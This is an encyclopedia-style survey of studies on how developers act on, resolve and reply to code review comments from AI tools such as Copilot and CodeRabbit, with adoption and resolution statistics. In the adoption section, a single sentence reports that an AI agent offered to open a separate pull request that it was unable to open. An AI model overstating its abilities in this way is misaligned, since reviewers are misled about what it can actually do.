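# How Developers Respond to Code Review Comments Written by Language Models

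## Code review and what a language model adds to it

In code review, programmers examine a colleague's change to a program before it joins the team's shared code. The practice is routine in companies and open-source projects. For most of its history, people wrote all the comments, with some help from simple checking programs. Since the early 2020s, large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have also written review comments, which often appear on the same page as a colleague's. Researchers study what working developers do with these comments, what they think of them, and who they believe is accountable for code changed because of them.

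Code review descends from the formal code inspections of the 1970s, in which a group met and went through a program line by line. These meetings found defects but were slow and hard to schedule, and review gradually moved into software tools that let a colleague read a change whenever there is time. Review still takes a lot of time, and much of the interest in automating it comes from wanting to reduce that time. Dorner, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *Quo Vadis, Code Review?*, surveyed 100 developers at five companies, who reported a median of about three hours of reviewing a week. At Google, where at least one other developer must review every change, Vijayvergiya, Salawa and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices in Modern Code Review*, put the time spent at thousands of developer-years per year.

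### One change from submission to merge

Suppose a developer writes a short function that records when a customer's order arrives. The developer, who is the author of the change, works in a separate copy of the code and then opens a pull request, which is a proposed set of changes that others can inspect and discuss before anyone merges it into the shared code. The details below come from GitHub, a widely used code-hosting site, but other platforms work similarly.

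Suppose a reviewer reading the new code in a pull request notices that a function stores the time without a time zone. The reviewer attaches a comment to that exact line, which programmers call an inline comment. It may contain a code suggestion, which is replacement code that the author can apply directly. GitHub's *Incorporating feedback in your pull request* explains that when someone applies a suggestion, the site saves the new version as a commit, a recorded step in the code's history. GitHub lists both the person who made the suggestion and the person who applied it as co-authors, and the person who applied it is also the committer.

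The author can also fix the line by hand, or reply that the program only ever runs in one time zone and leave it alone. The comment and its replies form a thread, which someone marks as resolved when the matter seems settled. According to GitHub's *Commenting on a pull request*, the person who opened the pull request and anyone with write access to the project can do this, so an author can resolve a thread without changing the code.

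The reviewer finishes by submitting a review. GitHub's *Pull request reviews* lists three options: comment without giving a verdict, approve, or request changes. Administrators can require one or more approvals before a merge. Once the reviewer approves the order-time function, someone merges it and the pull request closes.

### What review is for

In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review* (2013), Bacchelli and Bird compared the reasons people at Microsoft gave for reviewing code with the comments reviewers wrote. They observed and interviewed 17 developers, surveyed 873 programmers and 165 managers, and sorted 570 review comments by content. Finding defects was the top reason for 44% of the programmers and the same share of managers, but only 14% of the comments concerned defects, mostly small logic errors such as an overlooked case. Another 29% suggested improvements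 unrelated to correctness, such as making code clearer, following better practices, or removing unused code. Such changes improve maintainability, which means they make the program easier for the next person to change.

Bacchelli and Bird attribute the shortage of defect comments to reviewers' limited understanding of the code. Questions and clarifications made up the second-largest group of comments, and programmers rated finding defects as the task that requires the most understanding of a change. Reviewers who already knew the files wrote more detailed and searching comments, while those who didn't tended to point out obvious errors. A language model starts in a position similar to that of the second group, because the only project information it has is what the tool gives it.

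Review also serves purposes that have little to do with the code being reviewed. All but one of the developers interviewed at Microsoft said that both the author and the reviewer learn from it. Some authors added a whole team's mailing list as an optional reviewer so that everybody would hear about the change. Managers valued having a second person who knew each part of the program, and they thought that regular review made people less possessive about their own parts. Dorner and colleagues add that a reviewer who approves a change shares responsibility for accepting it.

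The evidence for these social benefits is weaker than the evidence about defects. Only 12 of the 570 comments openly passed on knowledge, and Bacchelli and Bird acknowledge that awareness and learning leave little trace in a review tool, so they rely on what people told them. Later research on language models has the same problem, because a study that counts edits will score a comment as a failure if it teaches the author something but leads to no edit.

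### From fixed rules to free-form comments

Programs commented on code long before language models did. A static analyser examines source code without running it and reports any pattern for which somebody has written a rule, such as an unused variable or a badly formed date. Google had tried several analysers, but developers stopped using them, partly because they had to run them separately and partly because too many of the warnings were wrong. *Tricorder* (Sadowski, van Gogh and colleagues, 2015) describes the platform that replaced them, which posted its findings inside code review as "robot comments". The reviewer could click "Please fix", which turned the warning into a request from a colleague, or "Not useful". Google put analysers that received too many "Not useful" clicks on probation.

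Sadowski and colleagues, who built Tricorder, counted a report as an "effective false positive" if the developer chose not to act on it, even if the problem it reported was real. Google put the rate at just below 5% in a later account of the platform. The measure makes sense for someone maintaining a tool, because an ignored warning wastes time whether or not it is correct. It is less helpful for understanding developers, because it doesn't distinguish between those who don't believe a warning and those who don't need it.

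Fixed rules cannot check every coding guideline. Vijayvergiya and colleagues give the examples of naming conventions, which allow justified exceptions in old code, and the requirement that explanatory notes in a program be clear, which no precise rule can capture. Their system, AutoCommenter, uses a language model to check some of the guidelines that fixed rules cannot. They trained it on past review comments in which Google's reviewers had linked to a style document. It marks a place in the code and links to the guideline that the code breaks, so the code's author can look up the standard and decide whether it applies.

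General-purpose tools can comment on a wider range of problems, but their comments are less predictable. Copilot, GitHub's AI assistant, writes its criticism in ordinary prose, often adds replacement code, and can raise anything from a misspelt name to a security hole. A team can switch off a static rule it is tired of, but a free-form comment has no single rule behind it, although teams can give Copilot standing written instructions. GitHub notes that other people can see replies to Copilot's comments but Copilot cannot, and that on a second review it may repeat a comment someone has already resolved.

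*Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) compared ChatGPT's reviews with human reviews of the same 179 pull requests, in which the researchers could classify what the human reviewers had asked for. ChatGPT matched only 10% of the human comments. It also raised many issues that no human had mentioned, and about 40% of these pointed to a meaningful problem. The exact figures are specific to the model tested and will become outdated. Still, they suggest that a team adding such a tool gets a second, different list of concerns, and that someone has to separate the meaningful ones from the rest.

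### Who sees the comment first

How a company sets up the tool determines who does that sorting, and results from one set-up do not fully apply to another.

In the simpler arrangement, the model comments directly to the author, who is the first person to judge each comment and may be the only one. With Copilot, the author picks it from the list of reviewers and usually gets its comments in the pull request in less than 30 seconds. By default its review does not count as an approval, but GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced a setting that administrators can enable to let its approval count. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (Cihan, Haratian and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar bot, built on OpenAI's GPT-4, that the home-appliance company Beko ran alongside its human reviewers. Beko required authors to label each comment "resolved" if they had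 implemented it, "won't fix" if it was faulty or impossible to implement, and "closed" if they had passed it over for some other reason.

In the other arrangement, the model drafts comments for a human reviewer, who may keep, edit or drop each one before the code's author sees anything. Olewicki, Da Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of an LLM-based Review Assistant in Practice*, studied a tool of this kind, RevMate, at the software organisation Mozilla and the games company Ubisoft. An earlier report on the work, *Impact of LLM-based review comment generation in practice*, covers 587 reviews. The author receives only the comments that a colleague has chosen to keep. A comment can therefore be accepted at two stages, first when the reviewer keeps it and again when the author acts on it, and a high acceptance rate at one stage is weak evidence of a high rate at the other.

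Some reviewer-side tools only help the reviewer read and write nothing for the author. For *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance*, Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues (2025) built two versions of such a tool at the Swedish company WirelessCar. One showed the reviewer a summary and possible concerns before they began, while the other responded only when asked. They built the second version partly because they worried about anchoring, the tendency for the first information a person sees to influence where they look and what they conclude. A reviewer who starts from the model's list may examine the listed lines closely and skim the rest.

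Developers can also run a model privately before opening a pull request. GitHub's *Code review in the age of AI* recommends this so that colleagues never see the trivial errors. Researchers who study pull request records will not see these errors either.

### Believing, acting and answering for the result

A developer may believe a comment, act on it, and feel responsible for the result. Any of these can easily happen without the others, so the single term "acceptance" obscures the differences between them.

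Cirisci, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Developer-Analyzer Interactions in Code Reviews*, reproduce a thread from Amazon in which a static analyser flagged a time stored without a time zone, the same flaw as in the order-time function. One reviewer asked the developer to fix it if that was not too much work. The developer posted the output with and without the zone and saw no benefit for their purposes, so the reviewer dropped the request. The code stayed as it was, although nobody disputed the warning. Cirisci and colleagues classify such cases as "accept finding but reject remediation".

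Authors also sometimes act on warnings that are wrong. Google describes an analyser that flags an ambiguous search command on the assumption that the programmer has confused two kinds of search. Sometimes the programmer meant what they wrote but rewrites the line anyway because the alternative is easier to read. Google also mentions peer pressure from reviewers as a reason authors deal with warnings, so an author may change the code without believing the warning is right.

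Trust here means a developer's willingness to rely on a tool's comments without checking each one from scratch. It is broader than belief in a single comment, because a developer can confirm that one comment is correct and still distrust the tool. Acting on a comment means changing the code in response, by applying the suggestion or rewriting the line. Researchers usually infer action from an adoption rate, the share of code suggestions they can trace into the merged code, or a resolution rate, the share of comments whose thread someone marked as resolved.

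Felt accountability is a person's own expectation of having to justify their decisions to others and answer for the results. A company can assign responsibility by policy, and GitHub records who committed the code, but neither determines whether that person feels accountable. Code ownership is the sense that code is one's own, with the knowledge and willingness to explain and maintain it. The two usually go together, but a developer who applies a suggestion they only partly understand may expect to be blamed if it fails and still be unable to explain the line a month later. The shared ownership that Microsoft's managers wanted from review is the same sense of ownership held by several people.

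*Evaluating Large Language Models for Code Review* (2025) recommends that the code's author, and never the model, implement each suggested change, to ensure accountability. That may help, but the author can follow this rule by accepting a suggestion with one click and hardly any thought, and Copilot's comments now include a "Fix with Copilot" button that hands the edit to another AI system. In *Engagement in Code Review*, Alami, Cassee and colleagues (2025) doubt that a model can provide the accountability that coworkers owe one another, however useful its feedback.

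All of this concerns code that a person submits and a model reviews. Having a person review an AI-authored pull request raises different problems. *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (2026) notes that a reviewer can ask a colleague what a change was meant to do, but cannot question a model about its intent in the same way. Studies of that case are relevant here only where they bear on human oversight. In projects that require approvals, GitHub does not count the approval of the person who asked Copilot to write the change, so someone else has to review it. One developer in Dorner and colleagues' survey doubted that a team could safely use AI both to write and to review code, because "the AI doesn't catch the mistake because it generated it". The two cases are increasingly hard to separate in practice, since a pull request opened under a person's name can contain any amount of model-written code,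 and the public record may not show how much.

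## Records of public projects: how often AI suggestions are adopted

Open-source projects on GitHub review code in public. Anyone can download the comments, the replies and every later version of the code, so researchers can check what happened to thousands of AI review comments without asking the developers involved. The records seldom show why developers acted as they did, because most people who ignore a comment leave no explanation.

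*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) compared AI and human reviewers across 278,790 inline comment threads in 300 projects. AI reviewers opened 155,397 of these threads, almost all on pull requests from human accounts, and people opened the other 123,393.

Each project had at least 100 stars (GitHub users' bookmarks), at least one closed pull request a month from 2022 to November 2025, and at least 100 pull requests that an AI had reviewed. The last requirement excludes teams that tried an AI reviewer and quickly gave it up, so the sample leans towards teams that found some use for one.

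### Tracing a suggestion into the merged code

GitHub shows whether an account belongs to a person or a bot, but many bots don't use language models. Zhong and colleagues therefore checked each bot's website and documentation by hand and found 16 AI reviewers, including Copilot, CodeRabbit, Gemini Code Assist, Cursor and Claude Code. They counted a bot's comments only from the date its maker announced "agentic" abilities, meaning the tool could plan its review and interact with the development environment.

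GitHub marks code suggestions in the text of a comment, so a program can find them. AI reviewers made 88,011 suggestions, which appeared in 56.6% of the threads they opened, while human reviewers made 25,673, which appeared in 20.8% of the threads they opened.

A suggestion counted as adopted if a later commit in the same pull request changed the exact line it was attached to, no subsequent commit undid the change, and someone merged the pull request. Authors also change lines for unrelated reasons, so the researchers added a test of resemblance. They treated each piece of code as a set of terms and divided the number of terms two pieces share by the size of the larger set:

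similarity(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / max(|A|, |B|)

The committed code had to be more similar to the suggestion than to the original line.

Suppose the original line in the order-time function is `created = datetime.now()` and an AI reviewer suggests `created = datetime.now(timezone.utc)`. The author types `created = datetime.now(tz=timezone.utc)` by hand. If we count only the names, the committed line has six terms. It shares five with the suggestion, for a similarity of 5/6, and three with the original, for 3/6. The suggestion counts as adopted even though the author didn't click the button to apply it.

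If the author instead calls an existing helper function and writes `created = utc_time()`, the line shares one term with each of the other versions, which gives 1/5 for the suggestion and 1/3 for the original. The test counts the suggestion as unadopted, although the comment led the author to fix the problem. The test can also count a suggestion as adopted when the author made the change because a human colleague had asked for it.

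### About the same number adopted, from over three times as many

By this test, authors adopted 16.6% of AI suggestions and 56.5% of human ones. Zhong and colleagues also used GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, to sort the suggestions into the feedback categories that Bacchelli and Bird developed at Microsoft. The model's labels closely matched a researcher's on a sample of 383 comments.

| Type of feedback | Human suggestions | Adopted | AI suggestions | Adopted |
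|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code improvement | 20,166 | 59.2% | 53,501 | 16.8% |
| Defects | 616 | 53.7% | 33,019 | 16.7% |
| Knowledge transfer | 2,038 | 75.8% | too few | – |
| Understanding | 1,354 | 51.0% | too few | – |
| Testing | too few | – | 833 | 7.6% |
| Effects elsewhere in the system | too few | – | 658 | 6.5% |
| Miscellaneous | 1,499 | 1.2% | too few | – |
| All | 25,673 | 56.5% | 88,011 | 16.6% |

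The mix of topics does not explain the gap. AI reviewers wrote far more about defects than people did, but authors adopted the AI reviewers' defect suggestions and general improvements at nearly the same rate. Both rates were about 40 percentage points below the human ones. Human suggestions that passed on project knowledge, such as the new name of a class or a local convention, had the highest adoption rate. AI reviewers rarely made such suggestions.

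AI reviewers contributed about as many adopted suggestions as people did, but made 3.4 times as many suggestions overall. Developers adopted about 14,600 of the 88,011 AI suggestions (16.6%) and about 14,500 of the 25,673 human suggestions (56.5%). For each adopted suggestion, about five others were not adopted when the reviewer was an AI, compared with fewer than one when the reviewer was a person.

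Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how long it takes to dismiss a poor suggestion and how valuable the good ones are, and adoption records measure neither. The best evidence for the tools is in the defect row, which works out to roughly 5,500 adopted AI suggestions, against about 330 from people. Human reviewers probably describe most defects in words and leave the author to write the fix, so this comparison understates how many of the bugs they find. Even so, several thousand adopted fixes is a substantial contribution.

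### Threads that end after one comment

Between 85.2% and 86.7% of the threads that AI reviewers opened ended after the first comment, depending on whether a person or an AI wrote the code. When people reviewed other people's code, 48.9% of threads went beyond one round.

An author can act on a comment without replying to it. Zhong and colleagues also checked whether a thread led to a related change in the merged code. This measure is broader than adoption because it includes comments written only in prose. For those comments, a language model judged whether later changes dealt with the point. On human-written code, 24.5% of AI-opened threads went straight from the opening comment to a related change, compared with 47.6% of threads opened by people. Roughly six in ten of the AI-opened threads seem to have ended with neither a reply nor a related change.

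Developers may leave AI comments unanswered partly because of how AI reviewers write. On human-written code, 87.7% of AI comments pointed out a weakness and proposed a fix without asking anything, compared with 31.3% of human comments. Human reviewers often asked for explanations instead, and 31% of their comments on human-written code were mainly attempts to understand it. Developers may feel more obliged to answer a colleague's question than to reply to a bot's proposed fix. The AI comments were also harder to read, scoring about 43 on a 100-point reading-ease scale, compared with an average of around 70 for human comments.

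Longer exchanges with an AI reviewer seldom ended in a change. After one human reply, 19.1% of threads ended in a related change, and after a further round between the AI and a person, only 7.2% did. Developers may reply mostly when they disagree. If so, threads with replies make AI comments look worse than the full record does.

The pattern reverses when a person reviews an AI-authored pull request. Those threads ran 11.8% longer than threads about human-written code, partly because the AI agent replies to reviewers. In one 16-turn exchange, the agent offered to open a separate pull request, and the reviewer eventually learned that it could not.

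### Why authors leave suggestions out

To find out why developers didn't adopt some AI suggestions, Zhong and colleagues randomly sampled 383 of them from threads where the code's author or another reviewer had responded. A language model proposed a reason for each, and a researcher made the final decision.

The most common reason, at 28.7%, was that the suggested code was wrong or would have broken something. In 24.0% of cases, the developer fixed the problem another way. In 16.4%, the suggestion was unnecessary or the code already handled the problem. In another 11.2%, the developer said the issue was fixed, but the researchers found no matching commit. Developers preferred their own design or style in 10.2% of cases and put off about 8.5% until later. The remaining 1.0% were unclear.

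Given these reasons, an unadopted suggestion was not necessarily useless. Developers who wrote a different fix, said they had fixed the issue, or postponed it make up about 44% of the sample, and most of them presumably agreed that there was something to fix. The 11.2% who said they had fixed the issue are the hardest to interpret, because some may have made the change in another file or pull request and some may have wanted to close the thread.

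*Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026), which takes its title from a developer's reply, quotes several responses of the same kinds. One developer answered a warning about unchecked input by pointing out that the check was four lines above. Another said the fix was in a follow-up commit. A search of the original pull request could miss such a fix.

All these explanations come from the minority of threads in which somebody replied, and people who didn't reply may have had different reasons. Better data may follow, since GitHub (2026) now lets users give a reason when they resolve a Copilot comment.

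### What adopted suggestions do to the code

Zhong and colleagues also measured source files before and after each adopted suggestion, applying only that suggestion's change. They could do this for 5,518 AI suggestions and 3,467 human ones. Of the 111 measures, nine differed significantly between AI and human suggestions. Six concerned cyclomatic complexity, the number of separate paths a program can take through a piece of code, and three concerned size.

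Adopted AI suggestions slightly raised code complexity on average, while adopted human suggestions slightly lowered it. On one of the simpler measures, which adds up the complexity of a file's functions, the average change was +0.044 for AI suggestions and −0.063 for human ones. That is about one extra path through the code for every 23 AI suggestions and one fewer for every 16 human ones. AI suggestions also added more code, an average of 0.241 lines each compared with 0.087 for human suggestions.

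These differences are small, and with thousands of cases a statistical test can detect differences far too small for a programmer to notice. They could add up in a project that accepts AI suggestions for years, but the study did not track this. Added complexity is also not always bad. A check for a missing value adds a path to the program but may prevent a crash, and AI reviewers proposed many more defect fixes than people did. The measures don't cover security or the likelihood of future bugs, so they can't show whether the extra code was worth having.

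Results also varied between products. Adopted suggestions from Greptile, one of the smaller tools, reduced complexity by an average of 0.979, a much larger change than either overall average. Copilot, CodeRabbit, Gemini Code Assist and Claude Code did not differ significantly from the AI average on any of the 111 measures.

### What developers write back to CodeRabbit

Developers respond to review comments with replies as well as edits. Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied replies to CodeRabbit in *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*. In March 2026, CodeRabbit was the most installed code review app on GitHub's marketplace. It gives its language model a map of how a program's parts depend on one another, the output of more than 25 conventional analysers, and information from past issues and earlier feedback.

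The data run from CodeRabbit's release in September 2023 to the end of September 2025. Lin and colleagues kept 239 projects with permissive licences, each with more than 20 pull requests in which a comment addressed CodeRabbit by name. CodeRabbit opened 332,693 inline threads in these projects. Developers replied in 31,073 of them, or about 9%, and the study covers only those threads.

The researchers sorted 297 replies by hand and used GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, to label the rest. Developers accepted the comment in 36.4% of cases, including those where they promised a later fix or opened a ticket for the problem. In 7.3% they brought in a colleague to discuss it, for example by asking the backend team whether a warning was right. They rejected the other 56.3%.

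The "rejected" category is broad. GPT-5.1 was instructed to use the discussion label only when the developer tagged another person, and to count any reply that fitted neither of the other categories as a rejection, so a developer who asked the bot to check its claim would normally be counted as rejecting the suggestion. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* records one such reply, in which a developer answered an AI warning about caching with "are you sure?" The share of firm refusals is therefore probably somewhat below 56.3%.

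Lin and colleagues found that developers considered 58.0% of the rejected comments invalid. These were false positives (43.3% of all rejections), comments outside the purpose of the pull request (10.0%), and redundant comments (4.7%). The false positives amounted to about a quarter of all the comments that developers answered. In one of them, CodeRabbit gave a critical warning that a page would keep requesting data forever, and the developer explained that the server decides whether there is another page to load.

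The researchers attributed 43.4% of the false positives to the tool misreading the code under review, and 43.0% to it misunderstanding how the whole system was meant to work. Only 10.3% occurred because the tool missed something in another file. Giving a model access to more of the project would not by itself stop it from misreading the code under review.

The other 42.0% of rejected comments were technically sound but unwelcome. In 23.7% of rejections, the developer had chosen an imperfect solution on purpose, and in 18.3%, they preferred their own style. CodeRabbit suggested that one developer add error handling to a new function, and the developer replied that they didn't intend to add any while the code was still a prototype. The comment was correct as general advice, and nothing in the changed lines showed that the developer had already considered error handling.

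Developers rejected comments about how the program functions and comments about how easy it is to maintain at nearly the same rate, 56.2% and 56.7%, but for different reasons. They called 35.1% of the functional comments invalid, compared with 25.1% of the maintenance comments. Maintenance comments more often conflicted with a deliberate choice or a preference. This fits the idea that comments about style are less clearly right or wrong than comments about bugs.

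Acceptance rose by about half a percentage point a month, or about 12.5 points over the two years, and rejection fell by a similar amount. A shrinking share of rejections were for invalid comments, and a growing share were deliberate trade-offs. CodeRabbit may have become more accurate, as Lin and colleagues conclude, but teams may also have learned to configure it or changed which comments they answer. The replies alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

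### Predicting which comments developers will reject

If rejections follow a pattern, a tool could withhold comments that developers are likely to reject. Lin and colleagues tested this by having models predict the outcome from the comment, either alone or with the code change. They scored the predictions on the 297 hand-labelled cases using F1, which combines precision (the share of predicted rejections that were real) with recall (the share of real rejections that the model predicted).

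Large models did badly when only prompted. GPT-5.1 scored between 6% and 24%, mostly because it rarely predicted a rejection, and the best large model reached 64%. Small models did better after training on the other 30,776 labelled replies. The best, a four-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3, reached an F1 of 76%, with 68% precision and 87% recall.

The trained model is less useful than its score suggests. A program that labelled every comment "rejected" would score about 72% on data with the study's overall rejection rate, since it would catch every rejection and be right 56.3% of the time. Precision matters more for a filter. On 100 comments with the same mix of outcomes, the trained model would hold back about 72, including some 49 that developers would have rejected and 23 that they would have accepted or discussed. Those 23 are about half of all the useful comments. A team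 with too many comments to handle might accept that loss, but a team that uses the tool to catch serious bugs probably shouldn't. The model also learned only from comments that received a reply, so nobody knows how well it would sort the other 91%.

### What else could explain the gap

Human and AI reviewers comment on different things, at different times and with different standing in the project. The 40-point gap in how often their suggestions were adopted in Zhong and colleagues' data therefore does not measure how much less often developers would adopt the same suggestion if a bot posted it.

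Human reviewers attach a code suggestion to about one thread in five, presumably when they know the fix and think it worth the code author's time, while AI reviewers do so in more than half of theirs. *How Do Developers Use Code Suggestions in Pull Request Reviews?* (2025) found that improvements were the most common kind of suggestion in 46 GitHub projects, ahead of style changes, fixes and documentation. A human reviewer may be the person whose approval the code author needs, so the author could adopt a mediocre suggestion to get the change merged. Code authors have less reason to do this when the reviewer is an AI.

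Adoption rates may also depend on when a comment was made and whether the pull request was merged. An AI reviewer can comment within seconds on a change that its author later abandons, and every suggestion on an unmerged pull request counts as unadopted. The human comments in Zhong and colleagues' data can date from as early as 2022, before the AI comments begin.

*Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (Sun, Kuang and colleagues, 2025), an independent study of four older AI reviewers in 51 projects, avoids some of these difficulties. It compared AI and human comments from the same projects over the same period, and only on merged pull requests. The study used language models to assess whether later changes addressed each comment. Developers had addressed 60.0% of the human comments and between 0.9% and 19.2% of the AI comments, depending on the tool.

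Many of the AI comments, such as summaries of the code or advice to test thoroughly, contained nothing specific to act on. Excluding these widens the gap from about 41 percentage points to about 50, because authors addressed about three quarters of the concrete human comments and about a quarter of the concrete comments from the best of the four tools. Two studies with different tools and methods agree, so abandoned pull requests or mismatched dates are unlikely to explain the whole gap. Neither study can rule out the effects of selective commenting or a colleague's authority.

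Both large studies rely on account names to label comments "human" or "AI", so the labels are uncertain. A reviewer can paste a chatbot's comment under their own name, and Zhong and colleagues count it as human even when the reviewer admits it. If reviewers pass on only the AI comments they agree with, the adoption rate for human comments includes some of the best AI comments.

GitHub's review comments also don't show which version of a tool produced them, so an average can combine a tool's first release with a much better one from a year later. For example, Zhong and colleagues count Copilot as an agentic reviewer from 19 May 2025, when GitHub announced a Copilot agent that writes code. GitHub's *Copilot code review now runs on an agentic architecture* (2026) announced the general release of an agentic design for the reviewer itself in March 2026, after a public preview and about four months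 after the study's data end. Many of the Copilot comments behind the 16.6% therefore probably came from a simpler system than the one developers use now.

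## Records of public projects: which comments get resolved

People on GitHub resolve most threads that AI reviewers open but adopt few of the tools' code suggestions. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* covers 54,713 comments that three AI tools left in 341 Python projects. People had resolved about 71% of the threads. Zhong and colleagues found that authors adopted 16.6% of AI code suggestions.

| Tool | Resolution rate | Resolved comments | All comments |
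|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 72.9% | 33,265 | 45,668 |
| Cursor | 67.2% | 4,554 | 6,778 |
| Codex (OpenAI's coding agent) | 54.8% | 1,242 | 2,267 |

The two figures are so far apart partly because they measure different things. Alenezi (2026) argues in *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* that a resolved thread does not prove that the code was fixed. Since August 2026, GitHub has let people give a reason when they resolve a Copilot comment, and the options include two refusals, "Won't fix" and "Incorrect". The 54,713 comments predate these options, so the resolved threads among them include an unknown number of refusals.

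The tools also comment on different things. About 88% of the resolved comments from Cursor and Codex concerned functional defects (code that does the wrong thing), compared with 18% for Copilot, which also commented often on documentation and better ways to approach a problem. Because of this difference, the resolution rates alone don't show which tool is more accurate.

The paper gives a cut-off in 2023, which cannot be right because Copilot's reviewer did not exist then. GitHub launched it on its website as a private preview in October 2024 (GitHub, 2024) and opened it to all Copilot subscribers the following February (GitHub, 2025). The researchers gathered the Copilot comments in early 2026, so the comments must date from between late 2024 and then. The 72.9% therefore mostly describes the reviewer as it was before GitHub released the agentic version.

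### Features of the comments that people resolve

The researchers used logistic regression, a method for yes-or-no outcomes, to estimate how each feature of a comment related to whether it was "useful", holding the other measured features constant. A comment counted as useful if someone had resolved its thread or said that they applied the advice.

Including a code suggestion made the clearest difference. By this definition, 75.5% of comments with a suggestion were useful, compared with 64.6% of those without one.

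Regression expresses such a difference as an odds ratio. The odds of an outcome are the number of times it happens divided by the number of times it doesn't. Among comments with a suggestion, 22,463 were useful and 7,295 were not, which gives odds of about 3.08 to 1. Among comments without one, 15,117 were useful and 8,289 were not, or about 1.82 to 1. The odds ratio is the first divided by the second, or 1.69. It falls to 1.62 once the regression accounts for the other features.

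An odds ratio of 1 would mean no difference. If a comment has a 64.6% chance of being useful without a suggestion, an odds ratio of 1.62 means it has about a 75% chance with one, which is much less than a 62% increase.

Even this modest effect may come from the kind of problem rather than the suggestion itself. A tool can most easily write replacement code for small problems with obvious fixes, and developers would probably resolve many of those comments quickly anyway.

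Longer comments did slightly worse, with an odds ratio of 0.93. The researchers measured length on a logarithmic scale, probably using natural logarithms. If so, a comment about 2.7 times as long had about 7% lower odds. The median length was 356 characters for useful comments and 405 for the others. Length mattered more for comments about functional defects, where the median was 480 characters for useful comments and 634 for the others.

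Comments without an explanation were useful 83.7% of the time, more often than any group of comments with one. This is weak evidence against explaining comments, because there were only 653 such comments and 89% of them concerned simple matters such as documentation, layout and naming. Among comments with an explanation, citing a rule raised the odds of being useful by about 14%, describing a benefit by 9% and pointing to an example by 8%.

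Even together, these features only weakly predict what will happen to a particular comment. The model's AUC (area under the curve) was only 0.58, even though the effects above are statistically significant. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen useful comment a higher score than a randomly chosen comment that was not useful, so guessing would achieve 0.5 and a perfect model would achieve 1.

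The model's features don't include whether the comment was correct, which is probably a large part of what the model is missing. The results also mostly describe Copilot, which wrote over four fifths of the comments. When the researchers tried to fit separate models for Cursor and Codex, they had too little data for reliable results.

### Comments that lead to edits

Sun and colleagues found that developers addressed far fewer AI comments than human ones. They also examined how the more successful AI comments differed from the rest, judging success by later edits to the code, not by the status of the thread.

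Sun and colleagues studied AI review tools that run through GitHub Actions, a service that starts a program when something happens in a project, such as someone opening a pull request. Developers add a short settings file that names the tool, and they can often choose the language model, rewrite its instructions or limit when it runs. In January 2025 the researchers picked the 16 most popular tools of this kind. They found 178 projects that had set one up and had at least 50 pull requests. In 37.1% of these projects the tool had left no comments, so counts of installations overstate how much teams use such tools.

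The researchers used two OpenAI language models to connect comments with edits. GPT-4.1 first identified the comments that contained a specific issue or suggestion. For each of these, o3-mini compared the file at the time of the comment with the merged version and checked whether the changes addressed the comment. If the file had not changed, the comment counted as unaddressed. On 150 hand-labelled comments, the models correctly separated addressed comments from the rest 91.5% of the time.

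Like the adoption test, this method can credit a comment with an edit that the author made for another reason, and it misses fixes in other files. The researchers also kept only English comments, which removed about three quarters of the AI comments on merged pull requests. Most of the removed comments were in Korean. That left 4,486 comments from four tools and 1,166 from people.

| Reviewer | Where the comments appear | Comments | Addressed | Addressed, specific comments only |
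|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-CodeReview | End of each file's changes | 2,831 | 4.2% | 7% |
| code-review-gpt | General comment on several files | 773 | 0.9% | 1% |
| CodeRabbit's ai-pr-reviewer | Particular lines | 713 | 19.2% | 25% |
| ai-codereviewer | Particular lines | 169 | 6.5% | 7% |
| People | Particular lines | 1,166 | 60.0% | 75% |

The rates in the "Addressed" column are shares of all comments, though Sun and colleagues sometimes describe them as shares of the specific comments. The last column gives the shares of the specific comments.

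Sun and colleagues recommend attaching comments to particular lines, since the two tools that did so had the highest rates. A developer who gets one long comment at the end of a file has to work out which line each point refers to. Without the vague comments, though, ai-codereviewer did no better than ChatGPT-CodeReview, and only CodeRabbit's tool had a clearly higher rate. That tool also gave its model more than 400 words of instructions, including one to avoid generalities, while ChatGPT-CodeReview used a short, generic request for a brief review. The four tools differ in so many ways that we can't tell how much of CodeRabbit's lead comes from placement.

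**Code in the comment.** Developers addressed 23.2% of the specific AI comments that were more than about half code, compared with 4.2% of those with no code. For human comments, the rates were 89.9% and 71.2%. The other study also found a higher resolution rate for comments with code suggestions. The link between code and action is the best supported of these findings because the two studies used different tools and different definitions of success. The link could still arise because problems with short, clear fixes are easier to deal with.

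**Brevity.** Sun and colleagues list concise comments among the more successful, but their evidence is weak. They trained a model to predict which comments developers would address, then measured how each feature affected its predictions. The correlation between a comment's length and its effect on the prediction was −0.24, weaker than the 0.3 they treat as meaningful. For AI comments alone, length was not among the ten most important features. Shortening a tool's comments may save developers some reading, but neither study gives much reason to expect more fixes.

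**Manual triggering.** A project can set a tool to run only under certain conditions, such as when someone adds a label to the pull request, which Sun and colleagues call manual triggering. For ChatGPT-CodeReview, developers addressed 12.8% of the specific comments from manual runs and 6.8% of those from automatic runs. For code-review-gpt, the figures were 22.2% and 0.5%. The manual figures are based on only 104 comments, of which developers addressed 15, and the difference for all the tools together was not statistically significant. People who ask for a review are probably also more interested in reading it, so requiring everyone to trigger reviews manually might not have the same effect.

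**The language model.** The choice of model ranked low among the predictors, and Sun and colleagues conclude that a more advanced model does not guarantee more fixes. But developers addressed 5.5% of specific comments from GPT-3.5 models and 16.4% from GPT-4 models in ChatGPT-CodeReview, the one tool with many comments from both generations. The projects that switched may have differed in other ways, but a threefold difference is large enough to take seriously. Both generations are now several years old, so the low rates in the table are a poor guide to current tools.

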